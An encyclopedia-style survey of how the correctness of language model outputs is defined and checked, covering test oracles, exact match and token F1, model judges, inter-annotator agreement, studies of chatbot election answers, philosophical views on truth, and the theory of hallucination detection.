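# How the correctness of language model outputs is defined and evaluated across domains

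## What it means for a model's output to be correct

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the output. People use language models for dates, diagnoses, translations, proofs and computer programs, and they usually need to know whether the output is correct. Developers compare models by their share of correct outputs on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Researchers who study a model's confidence need to know which of its answers were correct to judge whether the confidence was warranted. All of these groups need a standard of correctness and a procedure for applying it, and it helps to distinguish the two.

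### Correctness functions and oracles

A correctness function, c(prompt, output, reference), labels an output correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. The reference is an answer recorded in advance as correct. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) sort the functions in common use into three kinds. Some count the words that the output shares with the reference. Some turn both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. Some use a second language model, called a model judge, to check whether the output agrees with the reference. If a function returns a score, evaluators must also choose a cut-off for counting an output as correct. For one popular word-overlap score, Santilli and colleagues list several papers that set the cut-off at 0.5 and others that tried values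 from 0.1 to 1.0.

In *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026) discuss a model's five-step solution to a problem about ages. Seth is twice Brooke's age, in two years their ages will add up to 28, and the model has to find Seth's age. The reference answer is 16, and a simple correctness function would look for 16 at the end of the output. Dhillon and colleagues judge every partial solution separately. The model's solution goes wrong at step three, so the first two steps count as a correct response and anything longer counts as incorrect. Whoever defines the correctness function therefore also decides what counts as one output. They add that people care about more than one notion of correctness, such as factual accuracy and having certain desired properties.

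They write their rule as a function of only the prompt and the response, and call it an oracle. The term comes from software testing, where it dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle is any procedure or person that decides whether an output is correct, and it need not involve a reference. For example, if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, many networks are correct, and a program can check for the loop without comparing the drawing to a reference.

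The standard survey of the subject appeared in 2015. In it, Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a partial function from what a tester does and observes to true or false. "Partial" means that for some cases the oracle returns no verdict at all. They also define an imaginary oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. It lets them state two properties that a real oracle may have or lack:

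- An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct.
- An oracle is complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct.

A real oracle cannot in general be both sound (accepting no incorrect outputs) and complete (accepting every correct one). Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) illustrate this trade-off in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Human annotators judged 115 short answers correct and 26 incorrect, and their labels serve here as the ground truth. Exact match, which accepts an output only if it is identical to a reference answer, accepted none of the 26 incorrect answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, so on this sample it was sound but far from complete. A looser rule, which accepts any output that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 incorrect ones.

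The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable and affordable oracle for a given task. Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic oracle will work, the last resort is a person, who can draw on unwritten, informal expectations. However, human judgment is slow and costs money.

### Why free text is hard to score

Older machine-learning systems mostly chose from a fixed list of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", so each output could be scored with one comparison. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that language models, by contrast, have a practically unlimited range of possible outputs, and that the prompt sets the task as well as supplying the question. The same model may be asked to translate a sentence and then to do arithmetic.

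In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat scoring an output as deciding whether it belongs to A_Q, the set of correct answers to a question Q. If the set has only one member, comparing strings is enough. But most questions have too many correct answers to list, because the same point can be worded in many ways.

Multiple choice avoids this problem by reducing the set to a single option. But it also changes the task, because the model now has to tell a right answer from some wrong ones, which is easier than producing a right answer. To see how much easier, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with ten options each, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a two-option version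 of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, it was right 83% of the time.

Scoring free-text answers by their word overlap with a reference answer can penalize correct answers and reward wrong ones. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both errors. Asked how far sea levels will rise, a model answered "0.5–1.4 m" where the reference was "50–140 cm". The two answers mean the same thing, but the score is zero. Asked about a conjecture in computer science, a model answered "P is not equal to NP" where the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer is wrong because it names a different conjecture, but it scores 0.84 out of 1. Answering "rain" instead of "infrequent rain" is wrong as a description of southern California, but still scores 0.67.

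Such cases are not rare. Bulian and colleagues had people compare models' answers with reference answers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using only pairs that did not match exactly. The raters judged 55% of these pairs equivalent. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) describes a result on TruthfulQA in which a strict matching rule rejected every answer after a rewording that kept the meaning.

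Comparing texts with a language model instead of word counts helps, but the model can still underestimate how much a small change in wording alters the meaning. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested several models by having them rate the similarity between radiology reports and copies that differed by one negation, such as "no broken arm" for "broken arm". Even LLaMA 3.1, the paper's preferred model, tended to rate these pairs as too similar.

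Another example from Bulian and colleagues shows why the correctness function must take the prompt as an argument. "Secondary school" is an acceptable substitute for "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring, but not if the question is who is retiring. Comparing the two strings alone therefore cannot determine whether the substitute is acceptable.

### Where a verdict gets its authority

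*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as a software-test oracle. Its central question is what one could point to in defense of an "incorrect" verdict if the model's developer objected. Mughal and Bilal call this the source of authority and separate it from two things that researchers often mix with it. The first is the form of the check, which might be an assertion (a condition that the output must meet), an expected value, or a relation between two runs of the same program. The second is the mechanism used to compute the pass or fail, such as running the assertion, matching text, or asking a model.

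Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources of authority that a check of correctness can rely on. Their running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. If the programmer forgets the exception for centuries, the function returns "true" for 1900. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends heavily on which source of authority the check relies on.

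| Source of authority | What one would point to | Verdict on the faulty function | Studies with this as main source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification-derived | The written leap-year rule | Fail | 35 |
| Implementation-derived | The current code, or the tests already written for it | Pass, if those tests contain the same mistake or the code itself is the standard | 17 |
| Model-parametric | Whatever a language model retained from training | Fail if the model gets the century rule right, otherwise pass | 17 |
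| Human-elicited | A criterion or decision that a person supplies for this check | Depends on the person | 7 |
| Reference-differential | A separate program that does the same job | Fail, unless the other program has the same fault | 5 |
| Regression-from-prior-version | The previous release of the program | Pass if the fault is old, fail if it is new | 2 |
| Implicit-intrinsic | The absence of a crash or a malformed result | Pass, since "true" is a well-formed reply | 0 |

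A lasting written description of what the program should do counts as a specification, whoever wrote it, while a reviewer's decision about a single output counts as human-elicited. An instruction such as "decide whether this output is correct" is not a specification, because it doesn't describe how to handle leap years. Within the reference-differential group, a comparison is more informative when the second program is more independent of the first. Several versions written by the same language model may all lack the century rule, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of correctness.

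The form of a check does not show where its expected value came from. An assertion that a leap-year function must return "false" for 1900 looks the same whether an engineer copied the value from the calendar rule or a model guessed it. A reference answer in question answering is also an expected value, and it is only as authoritative as its source, which may be a specialist, an encyclopaedia, a hurried crowd worker or another model.

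For the same reason, "a model judged it" is a poor reply to the developer who objects, because it gives the mechanism but not the basis for the verdict. Of the 83 studies, 22 used a model judge. The verdicts were based on the model's own knowledge in nine studies, a specification in eight, human criteria in three, existing code in one, and a previous version in one. A judge given the leap-year rule and a judge relying only on its training may return the same verdict on 1900, but only the first judge's verdict can be checked against something outside the model.

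The difference can also affect scores. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but that human annotators, checking the facts, found to be correct. Model judges given only the reference answers scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while model judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. A reader who knew only that the judge was a model would not have known which scores to expect.

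Mughal and Bilal hold that the source limits how far anyone should trust a verdict, where trust means the independent basis for that verdict. They rank specifications highest, but they say explicitly that this ordering is a conceptual claim, not a result of measuring error rates. They allow that a defective specification can in practice be worse than a well-tested second program. Their evidence comes only from software testing, and they excluded studies that tested the language model itself. Their three questions seem to apply fairly easily to a medical answer or a legal summary, but their counts do not represent how people check language models' outputs in general.

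### Agreement beyond chance

Many of these sources lead back to people, and people differ. Before relying on human labels, researchers usually have two or more annotators label the same outputs and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time, and if nearly all outputs are correct they will agree most of the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The commonest measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

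κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each guessed at random, using each label at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than guessing, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two annotators label 100 answers. They both label 60 "correct" and 20 "incorrect", so observed agreement is 0.80. They disagree on the other 20, with each annotator labeling 10 of them "correct". Each annotator therefore says "correct" 70 times and "incorrect" 30 times. If they guessed independently at those rates, they would both say "correct" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "incorrect" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between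 what guessing would produce and perfect agreement.

If all 80 agreements are instead on "correct", and the other 20 answers still split 10 and 10, the two annotators never agree that an answer is wrong. Each annotator says "correct" 90 times, so expected agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, even though raw agreement is unchanged.

The effect is milder in real evaluations. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), two model judges from different families agreed on 92–99% of answers across a set of experiments, while kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.97. The lowest kappa came from a run with very few wrong answers, where a few disagreements can change kappa considerably. Having both numbers is therefore useful. Mughal and Bilal report both for their own screening of 385 records, in which two reviewers agreed on 90.4% of the decisions to keep or drop a record, with a kappa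 of 0.79.

Researchers also use kappa to measure how well correctness functions agree with human judgments. Santilli and colleagues used human labels on 450 outputs and found that model judges agreed most with the annotators. Some word-overlap and similarity scores showed no agreement beyond chance, because a badly chosen cut-off gave nearly every output the same label.

Annotators can reach a high kappa while applying the wrong standard. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) acknowledges this about its own labelling scheme, which sorts answers by how their meaning relates to the reference. Agreement shows that the labelling is reliable given the scheme, but not that the scheme is the right model of correctness. In a study by Feng and colleagues, two annotators who looked up the facts for themselves reached a kappa of 0.74 on 400 answers. By the resulting labels, about 30% of the answers that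 the original dataset marked incorrect were factually correct. The original labels recorded whether an answer matched the reference answer, while the new ones recorded whether it was factually correct. Agreement between annotators cannot establish which of those a benchmark should measure.

### The main views

Researchers disagree about what standard to judge outputs against. Many hold that correctness differs between domains, so a program and a diagnosis must be judged on different grounds. Some count an output as correct if it agrees with a corpus of examples that people have already labelled. Others prefer domain-specific oracles, such as running the code, checking the proof or querying the database. Some want a single verifier or model judge that works in every domain. Where no such check seems adequate, some have experts write criteria for each task and combine these with other checks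 in layers. Some researchers argue that competent people can disagree about an answer without anyone being wrong, and that the standard should then accept more than one answer as correct.

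## The view that correctness depends on the domain

Many people who evaluate language models think that no single test of correctness will work for every output, because a proof, a translation and a piece of legal advice are correct for different reasons. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Outputs in different domains have to meet different standards.
2. It takes different evidence to show that an output meets each of these standards.
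3. So no single test can settle whether an output is correct in every domain.

The table below gives one output from each of eight domains, with the standard that people would normally apply to it.

| Domain | Output | What makes it correct | What has authority | What that standard leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | "If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, so n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd." | Each step follows from the steps before it | The rules of logic and the axioms | Whether this was the theorem anyone needed |
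| Code | A program that turns [3, 1, 4] into [1, 3, 4] | It gives the required result for every permitted input | The specification | Readability and speed, unless the specification covers them |
| Factual answer | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | Canberra is the capital | Public records | Whether the answer is any use to the person asking |
| Translation | "Séisme de méga-chevauchement" for "megathrust earthquake" | French earth scientists use this term for the same thing | Specialist texts and terminology databases | Whether a lay reader would understand it |
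| Summary | "The drug lowered blood pressure but did not reduce deaths." | The trial report supports it, and it omits nothing the reader needs | The report being summarized | Whether the report itself is right |
| Clinical advice | "Call an ambulance now," to someone with sudden crushing chest pain | It is the best course given what is known about the patient | Clinical guidelines and physicians' judgment | How the patient actually fares |
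| Legal advice | "In England, a contract to sell a house must be in writing." | The law in force there says so | Statutes and court rulings | Whether the law is fair |
| Contested moral question | "Eating meat is wrong." | Disputed | No agreed authority | Depends on the standard: scoring the answer for balance leaves out whether it is true |

### Do the steps hold?

The standards in the table do seem to differ. If the proof about odd numbers is valid now, it always will be, but Parliament could change the rule about house sales next year.

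A sentence can also be correct by one domain's standard and incorrect by another's. "Tomatoes are vegetables" is wrong in a botany exam, because a tomato is a fruit, but it was right in US customs law in 1893, when the Supreme Court ruled that imported tomatoes were subject to the duty on vegetables. The botanist and the court may have been making different claims, since "vegetable" can have two meanings, but a checker that is given only the words still has to determine which claim they express.

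The boundaries between domains are harder to define. Law and medicine are subjects, while translation and summarization are tasks that apply to any subject, so a summary of a court ruling falls under two rows of the table. Philosophers who think truth differs between domains face the same problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* lists among the objections to their view. An evaluator can score each claim in an output separately, but someone still has to decide which standard applies to each.

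A different standard does not always need a different kind of test, though the premise about evidence is true in many cases. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, asked four language models for the French equivalents of 160 English technical terms, half from the earth sciences and half from language technology. The right translation can depend on the field, since a word like "cloud" refers to different things in the two. The texts to consult also differed by field, but the procedure was the same. A professional translator checked every answer against specialist texts and terminology databases. An answer got full credit if it listed the main French term as the main one, partial credit if it listed that term as secondary or rare, and no credit if the term was missing.

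The conclusion does not quite follow either, because a program that identifies an output's domain and then applies that domain's standard is a single test. The premises support only the weaker claim that no test will work everywhere if it ignores the domain. In the correctness function c(prompt, output, reference), information about the standard has to come in through one of the existing inputs or an extra one.

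### Place, date and purpose

Knowing the domain may not be enough to determine the standard of correctness. The correct answer to "When is the last day to register to vote?" depends on where the voter lives and which election is meant. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) puts the number of US election jurisdictions at 10,000. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that deadlines, polling places and candidate lists can differ by state, county or precinct, and that they change with every election.

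The largest test of chatbots on such questions ran before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and its founder described the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). According to the article, the researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches and gave them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

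In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In the NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) writes that Anthropic said part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

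An outdated answer may well have been correct when someone wrote it. For example, a benchmark that recorded a deadline from the previous election as its reference answer would now mark that outdated deadline as correct.

How much an error matters also depends on the answer's purpose. The researchers also counted the answers that could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step, which came to 5.9%. So more than half of the faulty answers contained errors that probably would not have kept anyone from voting. For instance, a registration deadline that is three days too early is as inaccurate as one that is three days too late, but only the late one is likely to stop someone from voting. One of the errors McQue describes was harmful in this way, because Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

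An answer can also contain no errors and still leave out information a voter needs. States United collected 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026, checked their factual claims against official state sources, and found no errors. But 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate. Responses that made no claims also partly explain the lack of errors. Google changed its format during the study, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were only lists of links.

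Other studies of election answers report very different failure rates, partly because they count different things as failures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that counted nearly a third of voting answers as incomplete or outdated. These studies used different questions, chatbots and dates, so their figures can't be compared directly. But Forum AI's two figures describe answers to the same set of questions, and they differ only because they define failure differently.

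It is unusually clear who has authority over voting information. States United argues for relying on official state websites because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. A good answer to "Where is my polling place?" is likewise a link to the state's lookup tool, since the chatbot does not have the voter's address. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers to that question, but in only 33.6% of its answers to the other questions.

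### Pluralism about truth

Philosophers have argued for much longer about a similar question, whether truth is the same thing in every subject. Traditional theories define truth the same way in all of them. For example, the correspondence theory holds that a statement is true if it fits the facts, and the coherence theory holds that it is true if it fits with a body of other beliefs.

Crispin Wright (2013), in *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, suggests that these theories failed because each took an account that was plausible for some subjects and applied it to all of them. He thinks correspondence works less well for mathematics and badly for comedy. People do say it's true that a joke is funny, but it is odd to think they have detected a fact that is independent of anyone's sense of humor.

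Wright accepts a constraint that he credits to Michael Lynch: a pluralist must explain why all these are forms of *truth*, and not several unrelated things that share a name. He distinguishes four basic ways to do this, and begins with these three:

- "True" might stretch its meaning from one use to the next, as "fixing" does in "fixing dinner" and "fixing a race". Wright doubts that this leads to an interesting pluralism.
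- "True" might work like "game", which covers chess and tennis because they share enough of a loose set of features. Wright finds this unpromising, because it is hard to say what the features of truth would be.
- There might be a single concept of truth, while the property that makes statements true varies by subject. Wright argued for this option in the 1990s and thinks that a version of it still works.

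On this last view, philosophers specify the concept of truth by listing principles that connect it with other concepts, such as assertion and belief. A property counts as truth in some subject only if it satisfies all of these principles there. Different properties might do so in mathematics and in comedy. In his earlier work, Wright proposed "superassertibility" as a candidate for some subjects. A statement is superassertible if there is good reason to assert it and that reason would survive any amount of further inquiry.

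Lynch defends a related view, on which truth is a role that different properties can play in different subjects. What all true statements have in common is that each has some property that plays this role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* notes that only strong pluralists deny that all true sentences are true in the same way, so moderate pluralists and their moderate opponents could in principle agree.

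### Dependence on context

In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin is concerned more with differences between occasions than between subjects. He says "France is hexagonal" is perhaps good enough for a general, but not for a geographer. He calls it a rough description and thinks there is nothing more to say about whether it is true or false. Similarly, he finds "Lord Raglan won the battle of Alma" acceptable in a school book, though it might not be in a work of historical research. The sentence exaggerates Raglan's part in the victory, since some of his subordinates never received his orders.

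Austin concludes that "true" and "false" belong to a general way of assessing whether something was the proper thing to say, given the facts, the audience and the purpose, and do not name anything simple. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the pragmatists, that whatever works is true. He also allows that some statements, such as the formulas in physics books, come close to being right for any audience and purpose. He thinks that what a statement leaves out can affect whether it is true. States United counted the lists of candidates for governor as accurate but incomplete, but Austin would probably not have separated accuracy from completeness so sharply.

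Charles Travis argues in *Pragmatics* (1997) that the same sentence can be plainly true on one occasion and plainly false on another, whereas Austin would call a rough description neither true nor false. In Travis's example, Pia paints the reddish leaves of her Japanese maple green. If she is talking about how the tree looks, "The leaves are green" is true. If she uses the same words to offer the leaves to a botanist who wants green ones for a study of leaf chemistry, what she says is false. Neither the leaves nor the meanings of the words have changed, so Travis concludes that what she says depends partly on the occasion.

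The voting results fit Austin's and Travis's views better than Wright's. All the questions are about one subject, but what counts as a good answer depends on the voter's address, the date and what the voter is trying to do.

### The objection that only the evidence differs

The strongest objection to the domain view is that "correct" means the same thing everywhere. A statement is correct if things are as it describes them, whether it is about prime numbers or chest pain. Mathematicians use proofs and doctors use clinical trials because numbers and diseases are different things that have to be studied in different ways. W. V. O. Quine made this point about truth in *Word and Object* (1960), arguing that true mathematical laws differ from true confessions only because laws differ from confessions, so there is no need for two kinds of truth.

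Reasoning that crosses domains supports the objection. If the law forbids anyone with uncontrolled seizures to drive, and a particular patient has uncontrolled seizures, then the law forbids that patient to drive. The first premise is legal and the second is medical. If "true" meant one thing in law and another in medicine, it would be unclear in what sense the conclusion had to be true.

Wright can accept much of this, because he too thinks that there is only one concept of truth. Kölbel argues in *True as Ambiguous* that the word "true" has more than one meaning, but Wright's pluralism does not need that. His claim is about what makes beliefs true, not about the evidence for them. He says that people have different kinds of reasons for believing things in physics and in comedy, but that this "is not to the point". Lynch can add that the argument about the driver preserves truth because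 its premises and conclusion each have some property that plays the same role.

Given this reply, defenders of the domain view cannot use the variety of proofs, trials and court rulings to argue that correctness itself varies, because the pluralists agree that a difference in evidence would not show this.

However, the objection works best for statements, and many language model outputs, such as sorting programs and draft emails, are neither true nor false. "Correct" can still have one meaning for all outputs if it means doing what the task requires. But evaluators still have to specify what each task requires, and the requirements for a program and an email have little in common. So the objector seems to be right that "correct" has a single meaning, but the domain view is right that evaluators need different standards.

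### Exact and adequate answers

Some recent work draws the main line between tasks with exact solutions and tasks with adequate ones, instead of between subjects. Rug, Böhmer and Pfattheicher (2025), in *From Logic to Language*, call a task formal if it has well-defined inputs and outputs, explicit rules, and results that one can verify objectively. Sorting a list is an example, and a solution scores either 1 or 0. Tasks such as raising a team's morale have vague goals and incomplete rules. For these they propose a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each quality that matters:

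Q(solution, problem) = (Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_N)

Their example is an email telling employees about a possible merger, scored for clarity, reassurance and professionalism. A clear but alarming draft might get (0.9, 0.2, 0.9), and a vague but soothing one (0.4, 0.8, 0.7). If all three qualities count equally, the clear draft has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.63. If reassurance counts double, the soothing draft does, by 0.68 to 0.55. Deciding which email is better therefore requires knowing both the scores and how much each quality matters, which depends on what the email is for.

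Rug and colleagues invented these numbers to illustrate a theory and did not test whether people would score real emails consistently. The two kinds of task are also less distinct than the examples suggest. Rug and colleagues note that one can turn part of a judgment about code quality into formal questions, such as whether a block of code is longer than a set number of lines. Voting advice mixes the two as well, since a deadline is either right or wrong but the whole answer can be more or less helpful.

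Other researchers call for evaluations that fit a particular profession, language or place. Minder and colleagues chose their task because terminology matters to specialist translators and most research on translation by language models deals with general language. In the university textbook *Natural Language Processing*, Arabov (2026) devotes a chapter to domain-specific evaluation and warns that the book's Tajik and Tatar examples do not replace evaluation in each language. The research organization ISD tested chatbots with 2,400 prompts about ten US states. It chose the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or might soon have to, which makes outdated answers easier to catch.

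### What the dispute changes for an evaluator

The philosophical dispute makes little difference to how evaluators check most outputs. They will still check a mathematical proof and look up a registration deadline on the state's website, whether or not mathematical truth is a special kind of truth and whether or not "correct" has one meaning. Both sides should also want to test a checker separately in each domain, since a checker that is reliable on algebra may be unreliable on contracts.

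The choice between theories of truth matters more for contested moral questions. Suppose a model's answer to whether eating meat is wrong holds up against every objection anyone can think of. If moral truth means fitting independent facts, surviving those objections is only evidence that the answer is true, and it could still be false. If moral truth is superassertibility, an answer is true as long as it would survive all further inquiry. An evaluator who doesn't want to take a side can score whether the answer presents the main positions fairly, but should report that this is a different standard.

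Differences in standards also make averages across domains hard to interpret, whichever theory of truth is right. A share of valid proofs and an average score for reassuring emails can both be 0.8, but their mean is not a share of anything. Reporting the two separately avoids the problem.

On either view, each test item needs to include the place, date and purpose. For a question about voter registration, the item should record the state, the election, how the voter plans to register, the official page that supports the reference answer, and the day someone last checked it. The reference answer also needs updating when the rules change. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for ChatGPT, which uses voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials and monitors for changes throughout the election period.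 If a benchmark's answers are updated less often than the chatbot's information, the benchmark may mark the chatbot wrong for giving the current deadline.

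## The case for labelled corpora

A labelled corpus is a collection of prompts with reference answers, such as a benchmark that records registration deadlines, or a collection of outputs that people have already marked correct or incorrect. Scoring outputs against such a corpus is attractive because people do the judging once, in advance. Anyone can then score any number of models with almost no further effort and get the same result as everyone else, and anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the label behind it.

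### How people make one

Corpus developers choose a sample of prompts and write guidelines for what counts as correct. Several annotators then label each item independently, and an adjudicator settles the cases where their labels conflict or the item itself looks faulty.

*ORCA* (Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of model answers to questions about audio recordings. The 2,000 questions came from two published benchmarks, and the answers came from 15 models. Annotators saw the question, the reference answer, a short rationale for it and the model's answer, and could play the recording if the text was not enough. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could flag problems such as an incomplete question, a wrong reference answer or their own lack of expertise. The annotators were 37 volunteers at a summer workshop and the researchers. They rated 3,580 answers,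 with an average of 2.7 ratings per answer.

Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for any number of annotators, was 0.76. The researchers then spent two weeks reviewing the flagged items. They changed 402 questions, corrected 73 reference answers and threw out the ratings on 545 questions, about a third of all ratings. Alpha was 0.82 on the remaining ratings and 0.59 on the discarded ones.

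Discarding contested items raises agreement in almost any corpus, so the increase does not show that the remaining labels are right. The 73 corrections are more informative, because the reference answers came from published benchmarks already in use, and about one in 27 needed fixing.

A corpus also covers only the kinds of prompts its makers sampled. For a third benchmark, Sedláček and colleagues drew 384 of its 5,305 questions, preserving the mix of categories and types of sound, but 136 of these were dropped because annotators flagged or skipped them. If the faulty questions tend to be the difficult ones, the remaining 248 will be easier than the benchmark as a whole.

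### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives 1 to an output that is identical to the reference answer and 0 to any other, though scoring programs usually ignore capital letters, punctuation and articles. Token F1 is more lenient and gives partial credit for shared words. It combines two fractions:

- Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the output.
- Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference.

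F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and the reference answer is "Marie Curie".

| Output | Right? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marie Curie | Yes | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| It was Marie Skłodowska Curie | Yes | 0 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0.57 |
| Pierre Curie | No | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
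| Not Marie Curie | No | 0 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |

Exact match marks both Marie Curie's full name and "Pierre Curie" as wrong. Token F1 barely separates the two, and it scores "Not Marie Curie" higher than her full name. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts both names, and a cut-off of 0.6 rejects both. A cut-off of 0.55 happens to classify both correctly, but it still accepts "Not Marie Curie".

Corpus makers can reduce the problem by recording more than one reference answer and counting only the best match. Adding "Marie Skłodowska Curie" raises the second output in the table to 0.75 and leaves "Pierre Curie" at 0.50. No list of reference answers helps with the denial, though.

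Formulas cause the same trouble as names. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) describes a benchmark question about the tension in a rope, where the reference answer was √6P/18 and a model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the benchmark's grader compared how they were written and gave the model zero. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) avoided this in its own set of 50 physics problems by adding numerical values to the questions, so that a program could compare the answers as numbers. The best defense of simple matching is probably that it works well if people write the questions with it in mind.

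### Are correct examples enough?

Correct statements are easy to find in any encyclopedia. Incorrect examples usually have to be written or found by someone who can tell they are false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that collecting them is worth the effort. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, they analyze a game between a detector and an adversary, in which the detector must determine whether a language model ever outputs a false statement.

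All possible statements form a list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A "language" here is a set of statements, and stands for everything that would be true if the world were a certain way. The detector knows which languages are possible but not which one is actual. The game then goes as follows:

1. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, to be the truth, and a set G of statements that the model outputs. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.
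2. The adversary reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member turns up eventually.
3. After each one, the detector may ask whether particular statements belong to G or to any of the possible languages. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates.

The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It does not have to identify that point.

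Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers in place of statements. The possible languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the adversary picks the even numbers as K. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of those, such as 3, are odd.

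A detector can win this particular game by remembering the smallest number it has seen. Once 2 has appeared, it will correctly take K to be the even numbers, and it can then go through the odd numbers until it finds one in G. (The paper offers this collection as one where no detector exists, but that seems to be a slip, since the collection meets the paper's own condition for detection.)

The detector won by working out which language was the true one. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Detection is possible for a collection of languages if and only if identification is, where identification means eventually naming K from its members alone, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. The proof has two halves:

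- If a program can identify K, a detector can run it, take its current guess as the truth, and check more and more statements for one that is in G but outside the guess.
- If a program can detect hallucinations, it can also be used to identify K. Take each candidate language in turn and pretend that it is the model's output. A candidate that lacks some member of K drops out when that member appears. A candidate that contains all of K and more drops out because the detector reports that it hallucinates. The first candidate left is K.

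Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when each language in the collection has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller language inside it also contains. For the multiples of 6, the tell-tale is the number 6, because the only languages that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of those is a smaller language inside the multiples of 6.

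Few collections meet this condition. For example, the collection made up of every finite set of numbers and the set of all numbers does not. Suppose the model outputs every number, so it hallucinates if K is finite but not if K is the set of all numbers. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector outputs "hallucinates", which it must eventually do because K might be {1}. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, because K might be {1, 2}, and so on for every number. Since every number appears, K is the set of all numbers and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector wrongly outputs "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

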